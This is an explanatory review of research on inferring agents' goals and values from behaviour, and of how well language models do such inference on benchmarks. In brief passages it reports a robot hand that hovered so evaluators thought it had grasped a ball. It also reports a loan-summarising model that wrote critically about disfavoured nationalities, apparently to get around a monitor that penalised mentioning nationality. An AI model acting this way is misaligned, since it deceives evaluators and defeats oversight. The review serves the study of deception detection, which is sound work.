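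How much the observer can learn depends on how the agent being watched learns. A *no-regret* learner may choose badly at first, but the average amount by which it falls short of the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as such a learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice was the best one, but may learn nothing about the other options. The proof uses a viewer who picks a thriller every time. She has no regret if only thrillers are good, and none if all genres are equally good, which is the case of Ng and Russell's constant reward. Any estimate of her tastes must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of those cases, however long the record.

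A viewer who follows the Boltzmann rule still sometimes picks options she values less. Suppose her choices settle at 70 per cent thrillers, 20 per cent comedies and 10 per cent westerns, with β = 1. Thrillers are then worth ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25 more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation as the record of her choices grows reduces the average error towards zero, if the viewer's estimates of her own tastes converge on the truth quickly enough. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weak if she rarely picks some of them.

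An agent whose mistakes are graded in this way reveals more about its preferences than one that has learned to choose perfectly. This extra information matters when the agent's favourite option is unavailable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues doubt that identifying only the best action would be very useful, because a helper may need a description of someone's preferences that still works in a different environment.

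### A known goal in a new setting

An observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to maximise may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that acts as if guided by a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what. It always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where the observer watched it. The observer knows the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, and has seen the agent try every option, but does not know the world model.

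In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to achieve as many good outcomes as possible. Forty per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Now the hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues write out two world models that match every observation so far and favour different treatments in the new setting. Their equations imply these success rates:

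| Setting | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone takes the drug, world model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone takes the drug, world model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The other 60 per cent of patients have never had healthy blood pressure, so nobody has seen how either treatment works on them in that condition. The agent must have some belief about this, but an observer can't infer it from the agent's past behaviour.

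The observer can still set limits on what the agent believes. Treatment 1 must have a success rate of at least 40 per cent, because of the patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, and the rate could be as high as 100 per cent, depending on the rest. For treatment 0 the range is 20 to 80 per cent. The agent may therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer could only place the difference between −100 and +100 points.

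Bellot and colleagues prove when such limits are tight enough to be useful. They call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every world model that fits the data. This is easier when the new setting resembles cases that were already common. For example, if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would have been better under every possible world model.

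The result concerns guarantees, so it considers every compatible world model, however strange. A doctor who knew how the drug worked might think one of the two models far more plausible, and an ideal observer with a prior over world models could still give a probability for each treatment. But the theorem also makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer knows the utility. In practice, the goal may be uncertain as well.

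Bellot and colleagues also prove that nobody can infer from behaviour alone how fair or harmful an AI system believes its own decisions are. This is a more direct limit on what an observer can learn about values than the one in the medical example.

### Judgements based on a partial view

People sometimes reveal their values by judging someone else's behaviour. Developers often train AI systems on ratings from human evaluators and treat the ratings as evidence of what people want. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) examines what happens when the evaluator cannot see everything the system did. It describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered in front of the ball instead, and evaluators who watched on video gave it good ratings because they thought it had succeeded.

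An observer who takes such a rating at face value wrongly concludes that the evaluator likes hovering hands. Knowing what the evaluator believed lets the observer correctly infer a preference for grasped balls. The food-truck example poses the same problem, except that the observer there interprets a walk instead of a rating.

Lang and Forré describe what happens in terms of *features*, meaning general properties such as "the ball was grasped". The evaluator's rating of a video is

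rating = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much the evaluator values it)

where the sum runs over all features. Even an observer who knows all the beliefs may be unable to recover the values. Suppose the evaluator cares about two features, whether the robot grasped the ball and whether it left the table undisturbed. In every video, the evaluator believes either that both are present, and gives a 5, or that neither is, and gives a 0. The two values must add up to 5, but they could be 5 and 0, or 0 and 5, or 8 and −3. A robot that grasps the ball and knocks everything over would then deserve a 5, a 0 or an 8. More videos of the same kind would not help, but one video of a messy grasp would settle the question.

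Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They concede that nobody can write down a real person's features and beliefs exactly, so they also ask when an approximate model of the evaluator would be enough. They suggest adapting large AI models to supply one, but have not yet tested this.

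### Thirty-six characters in a dungeon

These theorems show that actions can leave values open, but not how much they leave open in a typical case. Starace and Soule (2025) tried to measure this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* by observing agents to which they had assigned profiles. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, play characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of nine moral alignments from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, for a total of 36 profiles. An alignment combines good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic, as in Lawful Good or Chaotic Evil. The alignment that is neutral on both is called True Neutral.

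Starace and Soule call the alignments "belief systems", but they are much closer to values. An alignment is a lasting view of what is right and how far rules matter, rather than a belief about facts, such as whether a café is open. The motivations resemble goals, though a lasting love of wealth also ranks outcomes across situations, as values do, so the comparison is really between simple priorities and moral principles.

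In the final version of the game, the dungeon was a grid of 100 rooms. Most contained an encounter that posed a moral dilemma, such as a warden offering the character power over helpless prisoners. The character could engage with the encounter, disrupt it or ignore it. Some rooms held objects to take or leave, such as a heavy golden idol that would appeal to a character who values wealth but slow down one who values speed. Before each action, the character also asked a question about the room.

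The model played 17,400 episodes of about 90 steps each, for a total of over 1.5 million steps (Starace and Soule call each step a "sequence"). After filtering, 10,338 episodes and 1.2 million steps remained.

The observers were *classifiers*, neural networks trained on most of these episodes to name the character's profile and tested on 1,559 unseen episodes. They received the descriptions of the rooms and encounters, the actions and the characters' questions, but not the reasons the characters gave for acting. They identified 98 to 100 per cent of motivations correctly. Guessing would identify 11.1 per cent of alignments correctly. A recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step, identified about 24 per cent, and the best transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, identified 34.0 per cent.

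The transformer identified some alignments more easily than others, correctly labelling 59.4 per cent of Chaotic Evil characters but 23.2 per cent of Lawful Neutral ones. It often labelled ambiguous characters True Neutral. Starace and Soule's explanation is that decent behaviour has many possible motives, whereas few moral outlooks recommend betrayal. A character may help a stranger out of kindness, because the rules require it, or to keep things in balance. This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. The three evil alignments averaged 43.0 per cent, with Chaotic Evil at 59.4 and Lawful Evil at 41.6, so Neutral Evil must have scored about 28, below True Neutral's 33.9.

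An earlier version of the paper reported 49 per cent for alignments, and this figure still circulates. The two versions also differ in other ways.

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on alignments | 48.9% | 34.0% |
| Effect of training on easy contrasts first | Rise from under 20% to 47–49% | Slight fall, from 29.3% to 28.2% |
| Accuracy on True Neutral | 1% | 33.9% |
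| Average accuracy on evil alignments | 68% | 43.0% |
| Where ambiguous characters mostly went | Evil alignments | True Neutral |

The gap between motivations and alignments remained after the revision, but the detailed pattern of errors changed, so that pattern is weak evidence about which values are hard to detect in general.

### Does 34 per cent mark a limit?

In the earlier version, Starace and Soule called the difficulty with neutral characters "an information-theoretic barrier rather than a training artifact" and presented 48.9 per cent as a bound on what behaviour can reveal. In the revised version, they write that they cannot tell from their experiments whether the missing information is irrecoverable or their classifiers failed to recover it.

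The revised position is the right one, and the reason is simple. A classifier works out its guess from the behaviour, so the guess cannot contain more information about the alignment than the behaviour does. If Y is the true alignment, X the recorded behaviour and Ŷ the classifier's guess, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; X) ≤ H(Y)

Here I is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another, and H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about the alignment. Starace and Soule measured I(Y; Ŷ) at 0.52 *bits* (a bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss) and H(Y) at 3.17 bits. The behaviour therefore carries between 0.52 and 3.17 bits about alignment. In the log-loss decomposition, the information limit could be from 0 to 2.65 bits, and the inferential limit makes up the rest of the 2.65 bits.

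The classifier recovered 1.95 of the 2.00 bits of information about motivations, so the behaviour must contain almost all of it. Low accuracy would not prove that the information was absent, because a classifier can miss evidence that is there.

The classifiers may have missed some of the information in the actions. In an early, smaller version of the game, with about eight steps per episode, two standard statistical methods identified over 24 per cent of alignments using only summary figures for each episode. The recurrent networks did no better with ten times as many steps. Perhaps the extra steps were repetitive, or the networks made poor use of them.

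Researchers could in principle estimate the limit more closely, because anyone can run the observed agent, Llama 3.1-8B. They could give it the same situation under each of the 36 profiles, record how likely it was to take the observed action each time, and apply Bayes' rule over the whole episode to approximate the ideal observer for this game.

Starace and Soule also tested their trained classifiers on games played by three other language models. Accuracy on motivations fell to about 60 per cent. Accuracy on alignments was 16.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 21.5 per cent for Mistral-7B and 11.4 per cent for the larger Llama 3.3-70B. They describe this as a fall to chance, but only the Llama figure is that low. The classifier labelled 99 per cent of the characters played by Llama Lawful Good, although a language model judging a small sample rated Llama's role-play among the most faithful. Llama's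 characters asked questions nearly three times as long as those of the model the classifiers were trained on, and Starace and Soule attribute the failure to such differences of style. The classifiers had apparently learned how one model plays these characters rather than what the characters value.

The game itself may also limit what an observer can infer. Starace and Soule scored every possible action for how well it suits each alignment, and neighbouring alignments sometimes received identical scores. Where a Lawful Good and a Neutral Good character should do the same thing, no observer can tell them apart. The instructions were also clearer for motivations than for alignments. The prompt for wealth-seekers included the line "If it has value, you must have it", which translates directly into taking the idol. For alignments, the prompt gave only the name and a reference to the game's handbook.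 This may explain some of the difference between 98 and 34 per cent.

Finally, a character may not hold the values its prompt assigns. In one episode, a Chaotic Evil character who was offered power over prisoners reported the abuse to higher authorities, and it received 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule find this sort of behaviour throughout their data and suspect that Llama's safety training is responsible. They had discarded every episode that scored below 0.7 overall to keep only consistent characters, but because this choice scored 0.9, the filter cannot guarantee that the remaining evil characters acted evilly. If the assigned alignment did not govern a character's behaviour, a classifier that fails to identify that alignment has not necessarily missed anything about the character's values.

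### Whose goals does a language model have?

When a language model plays a character, such as the helpful Chaotic Evil one, its behaviour may reflect the character's aims, the model's own trained tendencies or a mixture of the two. The café example doesn't have this ambiguity, because the woman is one person with one set of tastes.

Testing a tool that detects deception requires examples in which a model definitely intends to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that deciding whether a model intends this requires claims about its beliefs and goals that are difficult to establish at best, and that in some cases there may be no determinate answer.

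A habit can look like a plan. A dog whines at the door, and its owner lets it out, thinking it needs the toilet, but it plays instead. The dog may have meant to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it let out. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in a language model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The researchers rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or training may have left it with a reflex to write harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question.

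Researchers often use role-play to get a model to deceive, placing it in a story that calls for deception. The model may be trying to make someone believe a falsehood, or it may only be following an instruction to write a deceitful character. Prompts can also appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts what it said elsewhere might be sincere.

Smith and colleagues recommend the same remedy as moving café B, which is to change the circumstances and see which explanation still fits. If the dog stops whining once its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably paying attention to what the owner thinks. With a language model, researchers can alter the prompt in many small ways, shift what the model appears to believe and check whether its actions change accordingly.

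Comparing choices across situations works less well for language models, however. The observer could combine the two café equations only because *w*, the woman's preference between the cafés, stayed the same when the distance changed. With a language model, the text that describes the situation can also change the character the model is playing, and the new character may have different goals. If the model behaves differently after a change of prompt, a researcher has to decide whether its goals changed or only its circumstances did.

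Researchers can limit the problem by keeping the instructions about character fixed and varying only the events. The results would then describe the model under those instructions. To learn what the model values more generally, researchers would have to look for tendencies that persist when the instructions change, such as a reluctance to harm prisoners even in characters that are supposed to be evil.

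## Can language models recognise a goal from part of an agent's actions?

Inferring goals is easier to test than inferring values, because an experimenter can give an agent a goal, record what it does and ask an observer to pick that goal from a list. In this task, called *goal recognition*, the observer receives the rules of the environment, the starting position, a set of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions in order, then ranks the candidates. If the agent took ten actions and the observer sees three, the observer has 30 per cent of the plan. The missing actions can come from any part of the plan.

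*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on such problems. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples or training for the task.

### Three actions out of eight

Many of the problems come from Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand moves lettered blocks one at a time. In one problem, D sits on A, which sits on C, and R sits on P. Blocks O, E and W stand alone on the table. One of about twenty candidate goals is a tower with P on A and A on W. The shortest plan for it takes eight actions, because the hand has to pick up and put down D, A, R and P. The observer sees only three:

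1. The hand lifts A off C.
2. It picks up P.
3. It puts P on A.

GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the experiment, inferred that a step was missing, since the hand could not pick up P while still holding A. It overlooked an earlier missing step, the removal of D from A, but chose the right tower because no other candidate had P on A.

GPT-5.4 chose the wrong goal when given a different record from the same starting position. In this record, the hand put O on W and then lifted R off P. Four candidate goals had O on W, including the true goal. GPT-5.4 again chose the tower of P, A and W, explaining that lifting R leaves the top of P clear, as that goal requires. But an agent that wanted A on W would be unlikely to start by putting O there, so an observer using inverse planning would have counted the first action heavily against this goal. The explanation may not reflect how GPT-5.4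 reached its answer, because the prompt asked for scores first and reasons afterwards.

For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues used a planning-based program that relies on *landmarks*, the actions that any agent with a given goal must take. The program scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that appear in the record. By that definition, the tower of P, A and W has six landmarks: lifting D, A and R off the blocks below them, picking up P, putting A on W and putting P on A. The first record contains three of these, so the tower scores 0.5. A rival tower, with P on O, O on W, W on E and E on R, has ten landmarks, but only picking up P appears in the record, so it scores 0.1.

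The program is fast and improves steadily as the record grows, but it is not an ideal observer because it does not account for how wasteful an action would be for each goal, and it ranks the goals instead of computing a posterior over them.

### What more of the plan adds

The researchers used four domains. Blocks World has about 20 candidate goals per problem. Campus has two candidates and plans of about five actions. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, has about seven candidates and plans of about 22 actions. Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven candidates, but its plans average 52 actions. The researchers used 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with the complete plan.

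Each model had to assign a probability to every candidate goal and list those with the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was on that list.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
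| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, became more accurate as it saw more actions, much as the landmark program did. GPT-5.4's accuracy also improved overall, despite a dip along the way. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Qwen often returned an empty or garbled answer, so its scores are a poor measure of its ability to recognise goals.

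A system can score higher on this measure by listing more goals. Given 10 per cent of the actions, GPT-OSS listed 4.9 goals on average and the landmark program listed 1.3. *Precision* corrects for this by giving a list of *n* goals only 1/*n* of a point if it includes the true goal. The landmark program had higher precision than GPT-OSS at the start (39.4 against 27.6 per cent), but GPT-OSS was ahead at the end (94.2 against 89.1 per cent).

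GPT-4o also performs better when judged by precision. As the record grew, its average list shrank from 4.1 goals to 1.8 while its accuracy stayed flat. If it had dropped candidates at random, it would have lost the true goal more often. Its precision roughly doubled, from 16.4 to 32.1 per cent, so it used some of the information in the extra actions, although Gusmão and colleagues treat the flat accuracy as a failure to integrate evidence. It benefited least where plans were longest. With about seven candidates, random choice gives a precision of around 14 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 13 per cent on the dock-worker problems even with the complete plan.

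When an observer sees a complete plan, little of its error can be due to missing evidence, because it can usually follow the actions to the end and check which candidate goal was achieved. GPT-5.4 still missed the goal in 23 per cent of these problems in Blocks World and 46 per cent in the dock-worker domain. In one case, it followed a long series of moves but got the position of one block in a ten-block tower wrong.

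The prompt did not specify whether the record was complete, which could excuse some of the models' errors. In another problem, the agent's four actions put C on U and U on T, which exactly matched one candidate goal. GPT-5.4 instead chose a taller tower with R between U and T, and suggested that the agent was partway through building it. This was a poor choice even if the record was incomplete, because the agent would have had to take apart what it had just built.

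### Do the models rely on world knowledge?

According to Gusmão and colleagues, a model that relies on what it already knows about a domain should do fairly well with little evidence, then stop improving as it gets more. They think GPT-4o fits this description. They also cite earlier work in which language models became much worse at planning when researchers replaced the familiar names of objects and actions with meaningless ones.

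General knowledge can help a model understand what "stack" means, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent wants P on A rather than P on O. The researchers suggest that world knowledge alone was enough in Campus, where GPT-4o's list included the true goal in every problem at every level of observation, but the goal-recognition results don't establish this. With 10 per cent of the actions, GPT-4o listed an average of 1.9 of the two goals, so its list was almost certain to include the true one. By the end it listed an average of 1.1 and still always included the true goal, which means that it had used the actions.

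A better test would be to rename everything in the problems and run them again, which Gusmão and colleagues leave for future work. They also ran each problem only once. Campus has 15 problems at each level, so one answer changes the score there by almost seven percentage points.

The difference between GPT-OSS and the two commercial models may simply reflect how much reasoning each did. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 *tokens*, or fragments of words, per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The required answer was the same for all three, so GPT-OSS evidently did a lot of reasoning before it wrote down any scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-OSS is better at using evidence or just used more tokens to work through it.

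### Splitting the inference into steps

Researchers can also organise that work themselves. Gelpí and colleagues call their method LLM-augmented inverse planning, or LAIP. It has three steps:

1. A language model proposes hypotheses about what the agent wants and gives each one a prior probability.
2. At each point on the agent's route, the model learns where the agent is and what it can see. Taking one hypothesis at a time, it estimates how likely the agent would be to take each available action.
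3. After the agent acts, a program applies Bayes' rule. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the next move.

They tested this on the restaurant task described earlier, which they modelled on the human food-truck experiments. The first study used only the route on which the agent walks towards the Japanese restaurant, turns back and eats Chinese food. The agent cannot tell whether the Japanese restaurant is open until it comes into view, and the observer learns at each step what the agent can see.

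GPT-4o chose among 20 hypotheses it had generated, each with a starting probability of 5 per cent. One hypothesis, that the agent prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, fits the route if the Japanese restaurant was closed. Three others, which describe weak or changeable preferences, fit better if it was open. The table shows how much probability each method gave to the fitting hypotheses.

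| Method | Restaurant closed: Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | Restaurant open: weak or changeable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Before any actions | 5% | 15% |
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| One prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Direct question | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it gave the hypotheses that fit the agent's actions less probability than they had before the agent moved. ReAct and Reflexion are general methods that prompt a model to reason in rounds or to reflect on its earlier attempts. With both, GPT-4o became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, which the agent ended up eating. This resembles the crude rule from the maze experiments, that an agent wants whatever it last moved towards.

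The first study has no exact answer to compare with because some of its 20 hypotheses are vague and overlap. The second study, described earlier, compares the models' answers with exact Bayesian answers on ten routes. The size of the correlations shows where each model went wrong.

| Model | Direct question | All the steps in one prompt | Separate steps, model applies Bayes' rule | Separate steps, program applies Bayes' rule |
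|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 | – | – | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o did well on the separate steps but not when asked only for the answer. Like some other models, GPT-3.5 could not combine its estimates. Many of those estimates must also have been poor, because its correlation reached only 0.62 even with exact arithmetic. The separate steps also give a model far more computation than a direct question does, which may explain part of the improvement.

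### Having a language model write the formal model

In LAIP, the language model still judges the likelihoods itself. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a planning program for that step too. Their system, LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model that can read text and images. From written instructions, Gemini writes a formal description of the environment, including what each action does. It then writes a model of the agent, which sets out the goals it might have, what it can see and how much effort its actions might take. Finally, it converts each picture of the scene into symbols, one grid square at a time.

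The program then works out what an agent with each possible combination of goals, beliefs and costs would do. It uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely each observed action was under each combination, and Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination. Baker and colleagues built such a model by hand for their food-truck scenes, whereas LIRAS builds a new one for each scene.

In one set of tests, a player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems, A to D, and needs coloured keys to open doors on the way. In one scene, the player goes up a few steps and turns right. If each key opens only one door, people think the player most likely wants gem B, because a player who wanted any of the others would have fetched the nearer blue keys on the left. When the instructions say that keys are reusable, the key on the right opens both doors on the way to gem A, so people consider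 A and B about equally likely from the same steps. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the other models that Ying and colleagues tested generally still favoured B.

The next table shows how closely each system's answers correlated with people's average ratings. In the astronaut task, the observer watches an astronaut cross different kinds of ground, sometimes stopping to collect packages, and has to infer how tiring each kind of ground is and how much the packages are worth.

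| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Gemini with its formal model, no inference program | OpenAI o3 | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gems, one key per door | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
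| Gems, two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Gems, keys open doors of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Gems, two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The second column of results helps show where Gemini failed. Gemini wrote a formal model good enough for the program to reach 0.80 on beliefs about the food trucks, but scored 0.03 when it had to draw the conclusions from that model itself. Its main difficulty on this task was therefore working out what the description implied about the agent, rather than describing the situation. On some of the gem tasks, however, the formal model did help Gemini.

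This result does not hold for every language model. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did about as well as LIRAS on most of the gem tasks without any outside program, but it was much weaker on the food truck tasks.

The scores measure agreement with people, who may be wrong. On nearly the same food-truck scenarios, Baker and colleagues' hand-built model correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. LIRAS matched that model on beliefs but agreed somewhat less with people's ratings of desires.

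Ying and colleagues also gave it a good deal of help. Their instructions spelled out the available actions and the grid size, and they discarded formal models that would not run and asked for new ones. They note that people often use common sense to fill in unstated rules, such as that nobody can walk through a building. They have not yet tried the method on less tidy scenes.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

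Every hybrid depends on its list of hypotheses, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates on the list, however badly they fit. Suppose the list omits the agent's real goal, which would have made its actions quite likely. The list contains two other goals with equal priors, and they give the actions probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001. The observer then gives the first of them a probability of 0.02 ÷ 0.021, or about 95 per cent, even though an agent with that goal would act this way only 2 per cent of the time. The posterior alone does not show this poor fit, but an observer can detect it by also checking how likely the actions are under the best hypothesis.

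Goal-recognition tests avoid this difficulty because the true goal is always among the candidates. Gelpí and colleagues came closer to an open-ended problem with Alice, the office worker whose forced meals misled the model when it was asked directly about her tastes. LAIP generated 20 hypotheses about her and, before each meal, six things she might do. Her actual choice could differ from all six, so the program compared its wording with that of each prediction and gave more weight to the closest ones.

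LAIP gave a combined probability of 0.37 to two of Alice's real preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 0.05 for the direct question. It treated a meal in a town with only fast food as revealing little about her tastes. But Alice ate Thai food only once and never ate Indian food, and the two preferences received almost the same probability (0.189 and 0.185). Someone who loves Indian food might well choose Thai when it is the most similar food available, but one Thai meal is weak evidence, and the success on Indian food may be partly luck.

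The list included one catch-all, that Alice's favourite was "something completely unexpected", which ended up with a probability of about 6 per cent. A catch-all is a reminder that the list may be incomplete, but it is hard to say how someone with an unknown preference would act. Gelpí and colleagues suggest revising the list as evidence comes in. They also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped explanations of people's behaviour, and that the exact arithmetic would then make these explanations look more rational than they are.

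### Goals in video and text

Outside planning puzzles, an observer usually has to work out what an agent did before inferring why. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests this with videos and written descriptions of one person looking for things at home. Gelpí and colleagues used only the text and the 300 questions about goals. GPT-4 answered 34.0 per cent correctly, LAIP with GPT-4 67.5 per cent, and people 74.0 per cent.

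Almost all of that improvement came from certain kinds of question. When the person had changed their mind about where things were, accuracy rose from 2.7 to 80.4 per cent, above the human score of 65.0. When the person still held a false belief, it rose only from 42.7 to 46.6 per cent, compared with 76.7 for people. Working through the steps evidently doesn't help much if the model misjudges how someone with a false belief would behave.

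*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) added a second person. The benchmark has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions in a simulated household, each shown partly in video and partly in text. In one example, Kevin asks where a magazine is, and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She may be trying to hinder him, or she may be trying to help but mistaken about what the cabinet contains. Because her actions fit both explanations, the question states that she knows what is in the cabinet, so the correct answer is that she is hindering him.

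Eighteen people answered a sample of the questions and got 93.5 per cent right. Among the general-purpose 2024 models in the original tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest at 56.4 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 50.6 per cent. Guessing among the three options would give about 33 per cent.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the models were misreading the videos. When they gave GPT-4o a correct account of everyone's actions, its score rose by only a few points, to 53.2 per cent. Their own hybrid method, LIMP, asked GPT-4o how likely each action and remark would be under each hypothesis, and reached 76.6 per cent. This step helped much more than the correct account did, since LIMP scored only 55.3 per cent without it.

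*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores on both benchmarks. Its GPT-4o score on MuMA-ToM is higher than the original, so the procedure probably differed, and it is safest to compare its scores only with each other. The table also includes AutoToM, an earlier hybrid that works out which mental states to model for each problem, and the paper's own method, PIP-ToM.

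| Observer | MuMA-ToM, all questions | MuMA-ToM, helping or hindering | MMToM-QA, goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5% | 94.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 63.6% | 57.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4% | 84.7% | 49.7% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.4% | 77.0% | 69.3% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.6% | 84.3% | 90.3% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 89.0% | 91.3% |

On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4 alone now does better than a hybrid built on GPT-4o, and the best hybrid roughly matches people overall. On MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 answered 98.0 per cent of belief questions correctly but only about half of goal questions.

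PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. It also identifies what kind of claim each possible answer makes and matches that claim with the right kind of evidence. For instance, it treats a remark as something a person said, which may be false, and not as a fact about where the magazine is. When Liao and colleagues removed the separate records from the GPT-4o version, accuracy on the MMToM-QA goal questions fell from 90.3 to 76.0 per cent. When they removed the matching instead, it fell to 70.5 per cent. Accuracy on the belief questions fell by no more than three points in either case.

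A further test suggests why goals are harder to infer than beliefs. Liao and colleagues tried answering questions by comparing each option with what the person had seen or remembered, without considering how someone with each goal would act. Where it could be applied, this shortcut answered every belief question correctly, but only 66 per cent of the questions about goals on MMToM-QA. What a person believes about an object is often what they last saw, so an observer who knows what they saw can tell what they believe. But watching someone search three cupboards doesn't directly show what they are looking for.

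## Can language models infer preferences from choices?

Unlike a goal, which ends when the agent reaches it, a preference lasts, so each new choice gives an observer more evidence about it. But one choice usually fits several preferences. Suppose a man can take 5 euros and leave a stranger 1, or they can each have 4, and he picks the equal split. He may care about the stranger, who gains 3 euros, or he may just dislike unequal splits. A second choice can help tell these apart. If he gets 3 euros either way and decides whether the stranger gets 3 or 5, he will pick 5 if he cares about the stranger and 3 if he dislikes inequality.

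### How people work out what others value

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis used choices like these to study how people learn a stranger's values. One player, the chooser, picks between two splits. The other player has no say, so the chooser has no reason to bargain or fear retaliation. Each of the four payoffs is a whole number from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁴ = 625 games. Participants predicted the same partner's choices over several rounds. Some predicted the choices of programmed agents whose preferences the researchers had set.

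The Utility Bayesian Model describes how an observer could learn from these rounds. A typical version of its utility function is

U = s × own^γ + a × other^γ − e × behind^γ − g × ahead^γ

"Own" and "other" are the two payoffs, "behind" is how much less the chooser gets than the other player, and "ahead" is how much more (each is zero when it doesn't apply). The weights *s*, *a*, *e* and *g* stand for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. If the exponent γ is above 1, large amounts count more than proportionally. The observer infers these weights by inverse planning, starting from a prior and revising it after each choice.

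Even with all 625 games, some people would be impossible to tell apart if γ were exactly 1. For example, one person might have weights of 1 for self-interest, 0.2 for altruism, 0.1 for envy and 0.3 for guilt, and another might have 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Both would get a utility of 4.0 from a split of 5 for themselves and 1 for the stranger, 1.6 from the reverse, and the same utility as each other from every other split. A curved function would distinguish them, and Stanley and colleagues found that sensitivity to other people's payoffs and to inequality does grow more than proportionally. But separating altruism from guilt then depends on getting the shape of the curve right.

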